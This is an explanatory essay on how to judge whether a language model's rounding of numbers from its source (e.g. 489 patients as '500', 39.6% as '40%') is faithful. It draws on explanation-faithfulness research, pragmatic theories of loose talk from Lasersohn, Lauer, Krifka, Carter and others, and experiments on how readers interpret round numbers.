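# Judging whether a model's rounding of a number it was given is faithful

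## Rounded numbers in summaries and rationales, and two meanings of faithfulness

People round numbers to make them simpler to say or remember, and large language models, which learn from human text, do the same. A model that reads "489 patients" in a medical report may write "500 patients" in its summary. Whoever checks the summary has to decide whether "500" is an ordinary use of language or a factual error. Researchers usually treat this as a question of faithfulness, but the word has two technical meanings, and the same number can be faithful in one sense and unfaithful in the other.

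Suppose a model reads a report on a drug trial with 489 patients and a response rate of 39.6%. Approval requires a response rate of at least 40%. The model writes "500 patients" and "40%". The numbers in the material, 489 and 39.6, are the source numbers, and the numbers the model writes in their place, 500 and 40, are the reported numbers.

Rounding 489 patients to 500 is a relative change of 2.2%, while rounding a response rate of 39.6% to 40% is a relative change of only 1.0%. The smaller change is the harmful one, because a reader who believes 40% will think that the drug passed when it failed. The approval rule doesn't depend on the number of patients, so a reader who believes 500 will reach the same decision as one who believes 489. A judge who looks only at the size of each change would wrongly conclude that rounding the patient count was worse.

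### Faithful to the source, faithful to the reasoning

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers often confuse how well an output reflects the user's input with how well the written reasoning captures the process by which the model reached its decision. The first is source faithfulness, which a text has when it says nothing that the source does not support. The second is explanation faithfulness, which applies to rationales. A rationale is the reasoning or explanation that a model writes for its answer, including a "chain of thought" (the step-by-step working before the answer). The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that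 led to the output.

The 40% in the example can be unfaithful to the source but faithful to the model's reasoning. Suppose the model rounded 39.6 to 40, compared 40 with the requirement, and recommended approval because "the response rate was 40%, which meets the threshold". This rationale accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation, but it misreports the trial.

Now suppose that the model compared 39.6 with 40, recommended rejection, and wrote that "about 40% of patients responded, so the drug falls short". "About 40%" is a fair description of the trial, but it doesn't explain the rejection, because a response rate of 40% would have passed. The model rejected the drug over a shortfall of 0.4 percentage points, which the rationale leaves out.

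*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An observer who reads the rationale for approval can guess that the model rounds to whole percentages and would therefore approve a drug at 39.7% and reject one at 39.2%. The rationale for rejection doesn't show where the model draws its line.

Even within source faithfulness, practice is split on whether rounding is allowed, so whether "500 patients" counts as faithful depends on who wrote the guidelines. *CHI* (2026), a method for scoring errors in summaries, starts from the premise that summaries may legitimately round, convert units or derive new values. The annotation guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of automatic meeting minutes, are stricter: in the part on completeness, "Numbers, dates, and names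 must match." In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) let a model round when it turned rows of economic statistics into sentences, because the sentences sounded more natural. A second model, which they used to check the sentences, then marked claims false if they involved any rounding, and the team had to rewrite the checking model's instructions.

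### Changes that look like rounding

A checker has to establish that a number was rounded before judging the rounding. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *NumHG*, had annotators work out how journalists got from the numbers in 27,746 news articles to the single number in each headline. In 65% of cases the journalist had copied the number. In 17% the journalist had turned a word into a numeral, and in 8% the journalist had changed the number's notation. Arithmetic such as adding two counts made up about 5%, and rounding only 3%. The rounding figure is probably low, because the category covers only trimming digits after a decimal point, and 489 written as 500 has no obvious place in the scheme. Still, most of the differences a checker finds between source and summary may well have nothing to do with rounding.

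The trial report allows all of these:

| The model writes | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "500 patients" | Rounding: a nearby value on a coarser scale |
| "498 patients" | A copying error: two digits have swapped places, and 498 is no simpler than 489 |
| "396 responders per thousand" | The unit; the value is the same |
| "between 450 and 500 patients" | A range with stated limits, which is true |
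| "about 489 patients" | An approximator (a word such as "about" or "roughly" that marks a number as inexact), with no rounding |
| "four hundred and eighty-nine patients" | Digits into words; the value is the same |
| "hundreds of patients" | A vague word in place of the number, which is true but gives much less |
| "The trial missed its target" | The number is gone |

Several of these can happen at once. "Two in five patients" rounds 39.6% to 40% and then changes the notation, so a judge has to convert it back to a percentage before assessing the rounding. The effect of an approximator such as "about" also depends on the number it modifies. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) argues that when a speaker puts "around" before a count that is not round, a listener should infer that the speaker does not know the exact figure. "About 489 patients", unlike "about 500 patients", therefore suggests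 that the model does not know the exact figure, even though the report it was given includes it.

A number that matches the source is weak evidence that a summary is faithful. A manual review in *Averaging Bias* (2026) found a football summary in which Barcelona were six points clear, but in the source the manager was six games away from winning the title.

### Granularity, rounding cells and round numerals

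Rounding replaces a number with the nearest point on a scale. The spacing between points, such as one, ten or a hundred, is the scale's granularity. Each point therefore stands for a range of values, called its rounding cell. If the granularity is *g*, the cell of a reported number *r* runs from *r* − *g*/2 up to *r* + *g*/2.

For the patient count, this gives:

- in tens, 489 becomes 490, whose cell runs from 485 up to 495;
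- in fifties, 489 becomes 500, whose cell runs from 475 up to 525;
- in hundreds, 489 becomes 500, whose cell runs from 450 up to 550.

"500" is a correct rounding of 489 to the nearest fifty or hundred but not to the nearest ten, and readers can't tell from the numeral alone which scale the model used. "40%" is ambiguous in the same way. Numbers from 39.5 to 40.5 round to it in whole percentages, from 37.5 to 42.5 in fives, and from 35 to 45 in tens. The source number 39.6 falls in all three ranges. But a model that wrote "40.0%" would be wrong, because only numbers from 39.95 to 40.05 round to 40.0.

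The two roundings in the example deserve different treatment because a threshold falls inside the cell for "40%" but not the cell for "500 patients". The approval threshold, 40, is in the middle of every cell that "40%" could stand for. Values in the lower half of the cell fail and values in the upper half pass, but a reader can't tell from the reported number which half the trial's result was in.

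A test for whether two numbers round to the same value is easy to automate. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a protocol for checking the numbers in a model's output against a data record, counts two numbers as a rounded match if they are equal after rounding to *d* decimal places. With *d* = 0, 39.6 and 40 match because both round to 40. The match is arithmetically correct, but the rule doesn't check whether rounding moved the number across a threshold. The rule also never matches 489 with 500, because it doesn't round to tens or hundreds.

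Some numerals suit coarse scales better than others. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, list four features that make a numeral round in a system based on ten. The main one is being a single-digit multiple of a power of ten, as 40 and 500 are. The other three are related features built on five, two, and two and a half. People tend to use a numeral more often the more of these features it has. The numeral 40 has three, while numerals with none, such as 38, 39 or 489, are sharp. But roundness comes in degrees. The numeral 490 has none of the four features, yet it ends in a zero and is a point on the scale of tens.

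Whether a number sounds round depends on how people divide the unit and on the language, as well as on powers of ten. The linguist Manfred Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, observes that "forty-five minutes" sounds approximate while "forty minutes" sounds precise, and that "twenty-four hours" and "twenty-three hours" differ in the same way. People divide the hour into quarters, so 45 is a point on the quarter-hour scale and covers roughly 38 to 52 minutes. The number 40 appears only on the finer scale of five-minute steps, where it covers just a few minutes. In Krifka's counts of number words on the web, Norwegian pages used the word for 50 more often than those for 40 or 60, while Danish pages used it less often. Danish builds these words on twenties, which makes the word for 50 more awkward than the other two. A judge who treats trailing zeros as the mark of roundness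 will misread times, ages in months, angles and number words in some languages.

### Saying what is true and saying what is needed

Explanations of why people round a number they could copy exactly usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity that relies on a few shared expectations, which he called maxims. The maxim of Quality is to say only what one believes to be true and has evidence for. The maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.

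Grice knew that the maxims can clash. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* retells, a traveller asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is true but too vague for the traveller's needs, so it falls short of the maxim of Quantity. The explanation is that the speaker lacks the evidence to name a town, and naming one anyway would violate the maxim of Quality.

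Rounding 489 patients to "500" creates a different kind of clash, between Quantity and Quality. If nobody needs the last two digits, the second half of Quantity, which is to give no more information than needed, supports "500". Read as an exact count, however, "500 patients" is false, so Quality supports "489". The model could have satisfied Quality with less detail by writing "hundreds of patients", but it gave a specific number that was wrong. Krifka proposes applying Quality to the range a numeral stands for, so that the true value must lie within that range. On that reading, "forty" is true of 39 if it means 38 to 42, but false if it means exactly 40. Others hold that the rounded statement is strictly false but close enough, which makes it loose talk.

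The maxims of Quality and Quantity don't conflict over the response rate. Both maxims support giving 39.6%, because it is more accurate and a reader who wants to know whether the drug qualifies needs that digit. "40%" therefore can't be defended on the ground that people naturally leave out what is unnecessary.

Extra digits can also mislead, although Grice's view that wordiness earns milder criticism than falsehood suggests keeping every digit when in doubt. Grice noted that hearers may look for some special point in surplus information. Krifka gives the example of a road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign in 103 meters. Visitors find this absurdly exact, but they would find "100 meters" unremarkable. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, add that numbers from machines in particular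 can imply unwarranted precision.

A number can be falsely precise even when a model hasn't changed its digits. A response rate near 40% in a trial of 489 patients has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so another 489 patients could easily have produced 38% or 42%. "About 40%" therefore describes how well the drug works in general better than "39.6%", which suggests that the rate is known to a tenth of a point. But the decimal matters when the question is whether this trial met the requirement. Models can also create false precision by adding digits, for example by converting "5 miles" into "8.05 kilometers" or turning a source's "about 500" into an exact count. A judge should treat added digits as a new claim that needs its own support, not as rounding.

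### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that need only the two texts and some arithmetic, then move to checks that require knowing what the text is for. Failing an early check can settle the case, but a rounding that passes may still fail a later one.

1. Find the source number and confirm that the reported number measures the same thing, after undoing any change of unit or notation. This catches copying errors and correct digits attached to the wrong fact.
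2. Check that the source number lies in the rounding cell of the reported number, on a scale that people actually use for that kind of quantity. Both "500 patients" and "40%" pass.
3. Work out what the reported number claims in its context: an exact value or an approximate one, with or without an approximator.
4. Ask whether the dropped digits matter to the question under discussion, meaning the question that the text is there to answer. "500 patients" passes here, and "40%" fails if that question is approval.
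5. Look at the direction of the rounding across the whole text. A model that rounds the response rate up and the rate of side effects down has tilted the picture, even if each number would pass alone.
6. If the text is a rationale, test whether the reported number can account for the answer that the model gave.

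## Working out what a round number claims

The source number, 489, rounds to 500, so "500 patients" passes the arithmetic check, but linguists and philosophers disagree about whether "the trial had 500 patients" is true. Some think the sentence is false and that readers accept it because it is close enough. Others think it is true because "500" there stands for a range of values that includes 489. The difference matters to a judge because the trial report contradicts the sentence if it means exactly 500 patients, but proves it if it means between 450 and 550.

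### False but close enough

Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, imagines telling someone that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she arrived at fifteen seconds after three. A listener who complained would be unreasonable, but Lasersohn thinks the listener would also be right, because the statement was false. The speaker's only defence is that it was close enough to the truth for practical purposes.

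"500" seems to mean 500, not "around 500", because "The trial had 500 patients, but it had only 489" sounds odd. Similarly, if "three o'clock" could simply mean "around three", a speaker could say without contradiction that Mary was there by three but only turned up a few minutes later, and that sounds contradictory. Some words do have this kind of flexibility. For example, it isn't odd to say that someone is bald and has three hairs left.

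Lasersohn explains why people accept such sentences by giving each expression a pragmatic halo as well as its ordinary meaning, which decides whether a sentence is true. The halo is a set of values that differ from the ordinary meaning only in ways that people in that context can ignore. In a news summary, the halo of "500" might hold every whole number from 450 to 549, so the halo of the whole sentence would contain "the trial had 450 patients", "the trial had 451 patients" and so on. A sentence is close enough to true if at least one member of its halo is true. Here "the trial had 489 patients" is in the halo and is true, so the sentence is acceptable even though it is false.

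The word "exactly" shrinks the halo by removing the values furthest from the centre. Suppose Mary arrived at a time inside the halo of "three o'clock" but outside the halo of "exactly three o'clock". Then "Mary arrived at three" is close enough to true, but "Mary arrived at exactly three" isn't. The smaller halo can still include times very slightly before or after three, since people who say "exactly three o'clock" rarely care about milliseconds.

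Counts are more complicated than times. Lasersohn finds that "John has seven chairs" seems true even if John has more than seven, while "John has exactly seven chairs" does not. So with counts, "exactly" seems to change what makes the sentence true, not only how much slack it allows. If "500 patients" can mean "at least 500", it is literally true of a trial with 512 patients but false of one with 489. Rounding a count down can therefore leave a sentence literally true on that reading, but rounding it up, as the model did, can't.

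A difference belongs in the halo if it doesn't matter for the purpose at hand, whatever its size. In one of Lasersohn's examples, attackers are waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can count the townspeople as asleep while a few insomniacs are pottering around their houses, but not while a few lookouts are awake. The 11 patients the model added to the trial are like the insomniacs. The 0.4 percentage points it added to the response rate are like the lookouts, because in a summary about approval they change what the reader should do. The halo of "40%" in that summary therefore excludes 39.6%, so the sentence is false and not close enough to true.

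### What a loose speaker is committed to

Lauer's example in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* uses the same count as the trial. A speaker knows that exactly 489 people came to a rally and says that there were five hundred. Lauer agrees that the statement is false and often blameless, but argues that its literal meaning still has an effect.

The evidence comes from what speakers can say next. Someone planning the coffee for a council meeting asks how many people will come, and a colleague answers "thirty". The planner is pleased, because thirty people make a quorum. The colleague can't simply reply that there won't be a quorum because only 27 people are coming, but has to take back the first answer, for example with "actually". If the first answer had been "about thirty", the colleague would have nothing to take back.

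Lauer finds this surprising because speaker and listener may have agreed all along on how much slack to allow. If both take "by three" to mean "by five past three at the latest", nobody has come to believe anything false. Yet a speaker who then mentions being worried at 3:01 because Mary wasn't there still needs an "actually". Lauer explains this by proposing that anyone who makes a statement commits to acting as though they believe its literal content. The speaker can usually withdraw that commitment easily, but still has to do so.

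Speaking loosely is therefore a small risk, and Lauer thinks that before taking it, a speaker weighs whether the loose statement serves the present purpose and whether the exact truth is likely to matter later. The second consideration should count for more in a written summary than in conversation, because the reader usually can't ask a follow-up question and someone may later copy the patient count into a table that compares trial sizes.

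Loose talk carries a risk, so a speaker needs a reason for it. Lauer describes someone from Frankfurt who is asked where they are from when only the country matters. They won't answer "Berlin", although it would lead the listener to the correct country, because "Frankfurt" and "Germany" are just as easy to say. Similarly, if a study had 489 patients, a writer might say "500" because it is shorter and easier to remember. The number 488 is much closer but has neither advantage over 489, so a judge should treat it as an error even if nobody cares about one patient.

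On this account, approximators such as "around", unlike "exactly", change the literal content, so "around 500 patients" commits the writer only to a number near 500. Lauer points out that English seems to have no word that widens the slack without changing the literal claim, and argues that nobody would have a use for one. A speaker who added such a word would be treating the inaccuracy as important while staying committed to the exact number.

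### Coarse scales and fine scales

Krifka takes "forty" to stand for a range, so a speaker who rounds to it is not saying something false. The difficulty is explaining why listeners hear a range in "forty" but a single value in "thirty-eight".

Krifka's first answer, from 2002, relied on two general preferences, one for simple expressions and one for approximate interpretations. Simple expressions then pair with approximate interpretations, which leaves complex expressions for precise interpretations. Krifka later gave up the second preference. A seller asking one thousand euros for a car will not accept less just because a buyer says that people generally prefer approximate interpretations.

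The later argument needs only the preference for simple expressions. A speaker has to report a whole number between 1 and 100, and the listener regards each as equally likely, with a probability of 0.01. The speaker may be exact or may be approximating to within a tenth of the number, and the listener regards these as equally likely too. The speaker then says "thirty-eight", and the listener reasons as follows:

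1. If the speaker is approximating, "thirty-eight" stands for anything from about 34 to 42.
2. At that level of precision, "thirty-five", "thirty-six", "thirty-seven", "thirty-nine", "forty" and "forty-one" would all have conveyed practically the same information.
3. "Forty" is the shortest of these, so an approximating speaker would have said "forty".
4. The speaker didn't say "forty", so the speaker is being exact.

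The argument can't rule out approximation when the speaker says "forty", because an approximating speaker had no shorter word to choose. The listener therefore compares probabilities. The value must be 40 on the exact reading, which has a probability of 0.01. It can be anything from 36 to 44 on the approximate reading, and Krifka gives this a probability of 0.08. The correct figure is 0.09, because the range contains nine whole numbers. This correction slightly strengthens Krifka's case, since it favours the approximate reading by nine to one.

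Krifka makes a similar slip with "forty-five minutes". The range from 38 to 52 minutes contains fifteen whole minutes, not ten, while the range from 43 to 47 contains five. The quarter-hour scale is therefore three times as likely as the five-minute scale, whereas Krifka says it is twice as likely.

Bayes' rule gives much the same result without the intervals. Suppose that half of speakers approximate and always use a multiple of ten. The other half are exact, and the true value happens to be a multiple of ten a tenth of the time. The probability that a speaker who used a multiple of ten was approximating is then

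(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

The result depends heavily on how common approximation is. If only one speaker in ten approximates, the probability falls to 0.53, and if one in a hundred does, it falls to 0.09. So a reader who knows that a model copies nearly every number it is given should take "500 patients" as an exact count, and will be misled on the rare occasions when it rounds. If the model rounds freely, the reader will instead expect "500 patients" to be approximate.

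The other assumption, that exact values are seldom round, fails for numbers that somebody chose. A trial may have recruited exactly 500 patients because its planners set that target. If half of speakers approximate and the exact value is round half the time, the probability of approximation falls from 0.91 to 0.67. Thresholds are a clearer case. The number in "Approval requires 40%" is very round, but the regulator chose it and means it exactly. In "the response rate was 40%, which meets the 40% threshold", the first "40%" is an approximation and the second is exact. A reader who misses the difference won't see that the actual rate may be below the threshold.

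Siu, in *Interval-based Dynamics of Loose Talk*, builds a full theory on the idea that numerals stand for intervals. The interval's width depends on the standard of precision in force, and people can learn that standard from how someone uses a number. Suppose a basketball team accepts only players at least 180 cm tall. Peter is 179.5 cm and Mary is 177.5 cm, and the coach says that Peter is 180 cm tall but Mary is not. Listeners who know both heights learn that the coach will round up by half a centimetre but not by two and a half.

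The coach can influence how the team measures its players, but a model that summarises a trial can't influence how the regulator measures response rates. The coach's case therefore doesn't by itself justify "40%", even though 39.6 is also just under a cut-off. If the regulator rounds to whole percentages before applying the rule, the drug qualifies and "40%" is the appropriate number to report. If it doesn't, the model has rounded more coarsely than the rule allows. A judge needs to know how precisely the regulator applies the threshold before deciding what "40%" means.

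The interval theory has trouble explaining the evidence Lasersohn started from. If "three o'clock" stands for an interval that runs to five past, then "Mary arrived at three, but not until two minutes past" should be consistent. Siu accepts that the sentence sounds wrong but argues that both sides must explain this by how people use language, so it doesn't favour the view that numerals stand for exact points.

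### Letting the question fix the range

With both halos and scales, context determines how much inaccuracy is acceptable. In an example from Carter's *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, this depends on the question under discussion. Pyotr leaves New York at 8 am and drives 796 miles to Chicago in 12 hours and 15 minutes. If people want to know when he arrived, they can accept "he drove 800 miles" but not "he arrived at 8 pm". If they want to know how many miles the trip added to his car, the reverse is true.

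Carter calls two possible situations pragmatically equivalent if they don't differ in any way that matters to the conversation. A simple statement communicates that the actual situation is pragmatically equivalent to one in which the statement is literally true. So "The trial had 500 patients" communicates that the trial didn't differ in any relevant way from one with exactly 500 patients, which is correct if the number matters only as a rough guide to the trial's size.

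Under the same definition, when the only question is whether the drug qualifies, the response rates equivalent to 40% are exactly those of 40% or more. "The response rate was 40%" therefore communicates that the rate was high enough to qualify, which is false.

Carter also notes that small differences can add up, so two situations may each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. Repeated rounding can cause the same problem. If one summary rounds 446 patients to 450 and a second, written from the first, rounds 450 to 500, each step may look harmless, but 446 is closer to 400 than to 500. A judge should therefore compare the final number with the original source, not with the previous summary.

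The order in which a text gives its numbers also matters. "Lena arrived at nine, but she did not arrive at nine exactly" is fine, while "Lena did not arrive at nine exactly, but she arrived at nine" is odd. In Carter's theory, "exactly" makes small differences relevant, and they stay relevant afterward. A sharp numeral has the same effect, so someone who has just said that Pyotr drove 796 miles can't then say that he drove 800. A summary can therefore introduce "500 patients" and give the exact count later, if it marks the change. A summary that begins with "489 patients" and later mentions "the 500 patients" will seem to contradict itself or to describe a different group.

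Carter objects to Lauer's account on the grounds that "Lena arrived at nine, but not at nine exactly" is acceptable. If the first clause committed the speaker to the exact time, the second would break that commitment, and the sentence should sound as bad as it does with the clauses reversed. The objection has some force, though "not exactly" may be a way of taking back the strict claim, much as "actually" is.

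Hoek (2019), in *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD*, combines the question under discussion with Krifka's scales. On this account, the writer and reader of the trial report treat patient counts as though they came only in whole hundreds, and ask how many patients there were to the nearest hundred. The loose reading must answer that question without going into finer detail, and it must be equivalent to the literal claim under the pretence that counts come only in whole hundreds. "Between 450 and 550 patients" meets both conditions. The only whole hundred in that range is 500, so under the pretence it is equivalent to "exactly 500 patients".

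Siu objects that Carter's theory has no step for rounding numbers before a calculation. Suppose that Mary is 180 cm tall and Peter is 90 cm tall, each to the nearest centimetre. People may accept that Mary is exactly twice as tall as Peter, because they round the heights before comparing them and apply "exactly" only to the comparison. Carter's theory instead starts from the unrounded heights and loosens the result. If Mary is 181 cm and Peter is 90.5 cm, the ratio of the unrounded heights is exactly two, but Peter's height rounds to 91 cm, so the ratio of the rounded heights is not.

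Siu found the same pattern in published writing. A web page called the $12.8 billion for two US immigration agencies "exactly 100 times as much" as the $128 million for another. The two agencies' budgets were $7.97 billion and $4.87 billion, which add up to $12.84 billion. So the word "exactly" doesn't guarantee that the numbers behind a calculation are exact. A model that rounds the trial's numbers before multiplying will get exactly 200 patients who responded, or 40% of 500, while the source numbers give about 194.

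### When the loose reading is stronger than the literal one

So far the loose reading has always been weaker than the literal one. For example, "between 450 and 550" is easier to satisfy than "exactly 500". Hoek observes that the loose reading need not be weaker, although almost all earlier theories of loose talk assumed that it must be.

Negation is the simplest counterexample. If Lena arrived at 9:02, "Lena didn't arrive at nine" is literally true, but in a conversation where two minutes don't matter, it would mislead a listener into thinking she arrived at a quite different time. Similarly, "The trial did not have 500 patients" is literally true of a trial with 489, but it suggests that the trial was much larger or smaller.

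Carter shows that Lasersohn's halos give the wrong result here. The halo of the negative sentence contains "the trial did not have 450 patients", "the trial did not have 451 patients" and so on. At least one of these must be true, so the sentence would count as close enough to true however many patients the trial had, even if it had exactly 500. The problem is the theory's rule that a sentence communicates only that some member of its halo is true. Since the sentence's literal meaning is always a member, under this rule the sentence can never communicate more than it literally means.

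This is the strengthening problem, and it isn't limited to negation. On one widely held view, a stick is literally "bent" if it has any curvature. Nearly every stick would then be bent, but people who call a stick bent mean that the curve is noticeable. *Pragmatic halos meet optimality theory* (2026) recounts Dinges's argument that a rival theory by Klecha has the same problem. Klecha's theory makes a claim less precise until it answers only the question that people care about. If the question is whether a stick is straight enough to walk with, the claim that it has some curvature doesn't help, because usable and unusable sticks both have some.

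Dinges solves this with Hoek's theory. People looking for a walking stick act as though slight curves didn't exist. For anyone who goes along with this, a stick that is bent at all must be substantially bent, so that is what "bent" communicates. Siu's 2026 paper instead repairs and combines the two older theories. It keeps Lasersohn's halos but no longer treats the message as "at least one of these is true". It also keeps Klecha's idea that listeners ask why a speaker chose one sentence over the alternatives, but the question under discussion no longer makes the content less precise. Listeners work out the message by comparing the sentence's halo with those of the other sentences the speaker could have used.

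A judge can use the problem without choosing between these solutions. Suppose a trial report gives response rates of 39.6% and 39.5% for two doses, and the summary reads "response rates differed between the doses". The summary is literally true and contains no number to check, but readers will assume that the difference was large enough to be worth mentioning. A checker that tests only for literal truth will miss this error, and it will also object to the rounded "500 patients".

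### Wording that blocks the approximate reading

The words around a round number can rule out an approximate reading. "More than 500 patients took part" is false of a trial with 489 patients, even though 489 is about 500. Likewise, "at least 40% of patients responded" and "the response rate reached 40%" are false if the rate was 39.6%.

The approximate reading would make little sense in phrases like "more than 500". Suppose "500" stood for everything from 450 to 550. A number would then have to exceed 550 to count as more than 500, and the phrase would be false of a trial with 512 patients. But people use "more than 500" for numbers like 512 all the time. The comparison needs a boundary, and the natural one is the exact value.

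Automatic checkers can easily misjudge a round number that follows words like "more than". A program that extracts "500" from "more than 500 patients" and compares it with a source figure of 489 will find that 489 can round to 500, and will pass a false sentence. It should read the comparison along with the number. The source supports "fewer than 500 patients" and "more than 480 patients", even though 489 rounds to 490, not 480, to the nearest ten.

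In some settings, a round number can't be read as approximate, even without any special wording. Krifka mentions arithmetic lessons, where a pupil asked to add 13 and 26 can't answer "forty" and claim to have been approximating. Prices, doses and legal limits are similar. A judge should therefore consider what kind of number it is as well as how round it is.

### Whether strictness is the default

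If the strict reading came first, a writer who rounds would have to justify rounding. Bolinger and Sandgren argue in *Strictly Speaking* that there is no reason to favour the strict reading. They start from the premise that words usually mean whatever they would have to mean for people to communicate with them as successfully as they do.

Bolinger and Sandgren give the example of a hiker who warns others not to drink from a pool because it is stagnant. A companion objects that the wind is causing slight currents, so the water isn't quite stagnant. The hiker can admit that this is right, strictly speaking, and still stand by the warning. Water becomes unsafe well before it stops moving, so the hiker's looser standard suited the purpose. Bolinger and Sandgren conclude that what the hiker said was true, not just close enough to true.

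They contrast this with a patient who complains of arthritis in the thigh. The patient means by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it, and doctors use the word only for joints, so the statement is false even if everyone understands it. We can tell that the patient is deferring to doctors because the strict meaning wouldn't frustrate any purpose the patient has, and because the patient, once corrected, would take back the statement and use the word differently. Deference can also lead to a looser standard. A botanist who tells the neighbours that the brownies contain nuts may mean to include peanuts, which botanists don't count as nuts.

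Lauer's examples don't clearly refute this view. The colleague who said "thirty" had to take it back only after the conversation turned from coffee to the quorum, which depends on the exact number. Bolinger and Sandgren could say "thirty" was true by the standard that suited coffee, and that the standard then changed. The hiker's companion, by contrast, raised a distinction that had no bearing on whether to drink the water.

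For each of the two numbers in the trial, it helps to ask whose standard the writer defers to. The writer of a summary that discusses approval uses "response rate" and "40%" as the regulator does, so "40%" is false if the regulator's standard is exact. A journalist who mentions "500 patients" to show that the trial was fairly large doesn't defer to anyone's exact count. A writer who uses the same words in a table of trial characteristics does defer to the exact count, because readers of such a table expect the number of patients actually enrolled.

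Bolinger and Sandgren also point out that a loose standard can be definite. People might agree, for example, that two events count as simultaneous if they happen within five seconds of each other. So a judge can accept "500 patients" without accepting every number that feels close.

### What the source has to support

The theories differ in what they would have a judge compare with the source, and in what could change the verdict on "500 patients":

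| Account | Does a source that gives 489 support "500 patients"? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lasersohn | Not literally, but the sentence is acceptable if the halo of "500" includes 489 | A reader for whom the 11 patients matter |
| Lauer | Not literally, and the writer remains committed to 500 | A later use that needs the exact count, or a rounding that gains nothing |
| Krifka | Yes, on a coarse scale | A setting in which people expect exact numbers |
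| Siu's interval theory | Yes, if the interval in force includes 489 | A stricter standard of precision |
| Carter and Hoek | It supports what the sentence communicates, though not its literal content | A different question under discussion |
| Bolinger and Sandgren | Yes, if the loose standard serves the purpose | Deference to someone who counts exactly |

If a guideline tells judges to reject "any statement that the source makes false", they will therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the summary. A judge who thinks like Lasersohn will reject "500 patients" and one who thinks like Krifka will accept it, although both may agree on what readers will believe. It is better to ask whether the source supports what the intended readers will take the number to mean. By that test, "500 patients" passes in a general description of the trial and "40%" fails in a summary about approval, whichever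 theory is right.

The theories disagree about who is at fault when a number moves to a new setting. Suppose a news summary describes a trial of 489 patients as having "500 patients", and someone copies that figure into a database of trial sizes. For Lasersohn and Lauer, the summary was already false, though this did no harm until somebody needed the exact count. For Krifka, and for Bolinger and Sandgren, the summary was true, and copying the figure into a database that treats every entry as exact created the error. A judge who knows that a model's summaries will feed such a database has good reason to follow Lauer and require "489".

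## How readers take round numbers, and what "about" adds

A rounded figure such as "500 patients" can misinform readers who take it as an exact count rather than a rough figure. Krifka's argument predicts that readers will take it as rough. Several groups of researchers have since tested this with readers, with conflicting results.

### What readers allow and what they understand

Katzir and Ariel tested Krifka's prediction against a view Ariel had defended in earlier work, that people take every numeral as exact unless something indicates otherwise. Ariel argues that speakers can use "nice" to mean "fairly nice" because no other word covers that meaning. But 41 has its own numeral, so listeners expect a speaker who means 41 to say "41" rather than "40". Krifka could answer that speakers sometimes switch to a scale containing only the tens, which has no separate word for 41. Ariel accepts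 that they can do this but thinks they rarely do.

In Experiment 1, 420 American English speakers read statements such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", each followed by the true count. Half the conditions used round numerals between 20 and 90, and the other half used sharp numerals two higher, such as 32. The true count either matched the statement or differed from it by 3, 7 or 14. Participants said whether the statement was "a reasonable description" of the true count.

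Readers know that people round, and they allow it. In Katzir and Ariel's study, readers were more willing to accept round numerals than sharp ones when the count was off by 3 or 7, but roundness made no clear difference when the count matched or was off by 14. For a gap of 3, the odds of acceptance in their statistical model were about 12 times higher for round numerals, with a plausible range of 3 to 43 times.

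Experiments 2a and 2b tested what participants thought the speaker had meant. Participants read a statement that gave a number alone, with "about" or with "exactly", and then judged a paraphrase that began "According to what John said". The paraphrase gave either the same number or an approximation. In Experiment 2a, with 236 people, the approximation was a range from three below the number to three above it, such as "27–33 marbles". In Experiment 2b, with 234 people, it was "close to 30 marbles".

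| Statement | Paraphrase | Accepted in 2a | Accepted in 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 marbles" | Same number | 99% | 99% |
| "30 marbles" | Approximation | 10% | 37% |
| "about 30 marbles" | Same number | 31% | 68% |
| "about 30 marbles" | Approximation | 86% | 87% |
| "exactly 30 marbles" | Same number | 99% | 99% |
| "exactly 30 marbles" | Approximation | 6% | 21% |

These figures combine round and sharp numerals. If Krifka is right, people should accept the approximation more often after "30" than after "32", but they did not clearly do so in either experiment.

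Experiment 2a has two weaknesses. It began with practice questions that taught people to accept a range after "about" and reject one after "exactly", which may have suggested that a range always needs an "about". Also, someone who hears "30" as approximate may have a different range in mind, or no particular range. Katzir and Ariel ran Experiment 2b, without the practice questions, to address both weaknesses.

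Acceptance after a bare numeral then rose from 10% to 37%, but the increase is hard to interpret. In the same experiment, 21% accepted "close to 30" as a paraphrase of "exactly 30", which they are unlikely to have heard as an approximation. Perhaps they reasoned that 30 is trivially close to 30. If as many people reasoned that way about the bare numeral, that leaves only about 16% who may have heard it as approximate. But "close to 30" can also suggest that the number isn't 30, which may have led some people who did hear "30" loosely to reject the paraphrase.

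Another method is to ask readers for the range. *Natural language of uncertainty* (Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues, 2015) varied the numbers and approximators in several hundred factual statements and asked online workers for the smallest and largest values that each phrase allowed. The two values were the same in 94% of answers for bare numbers, 97% for "exactly" and none for "about". But the study mixed round numbers with sharp ones and counts with measurements, so the 94% doesn't show how readers treat round numbers in particular. The workers also saw the statements in pairs that differed only in the approximator, so someone who had just given a range for "roughly 25%" may have given a single value for "25%" to mark the contrast.

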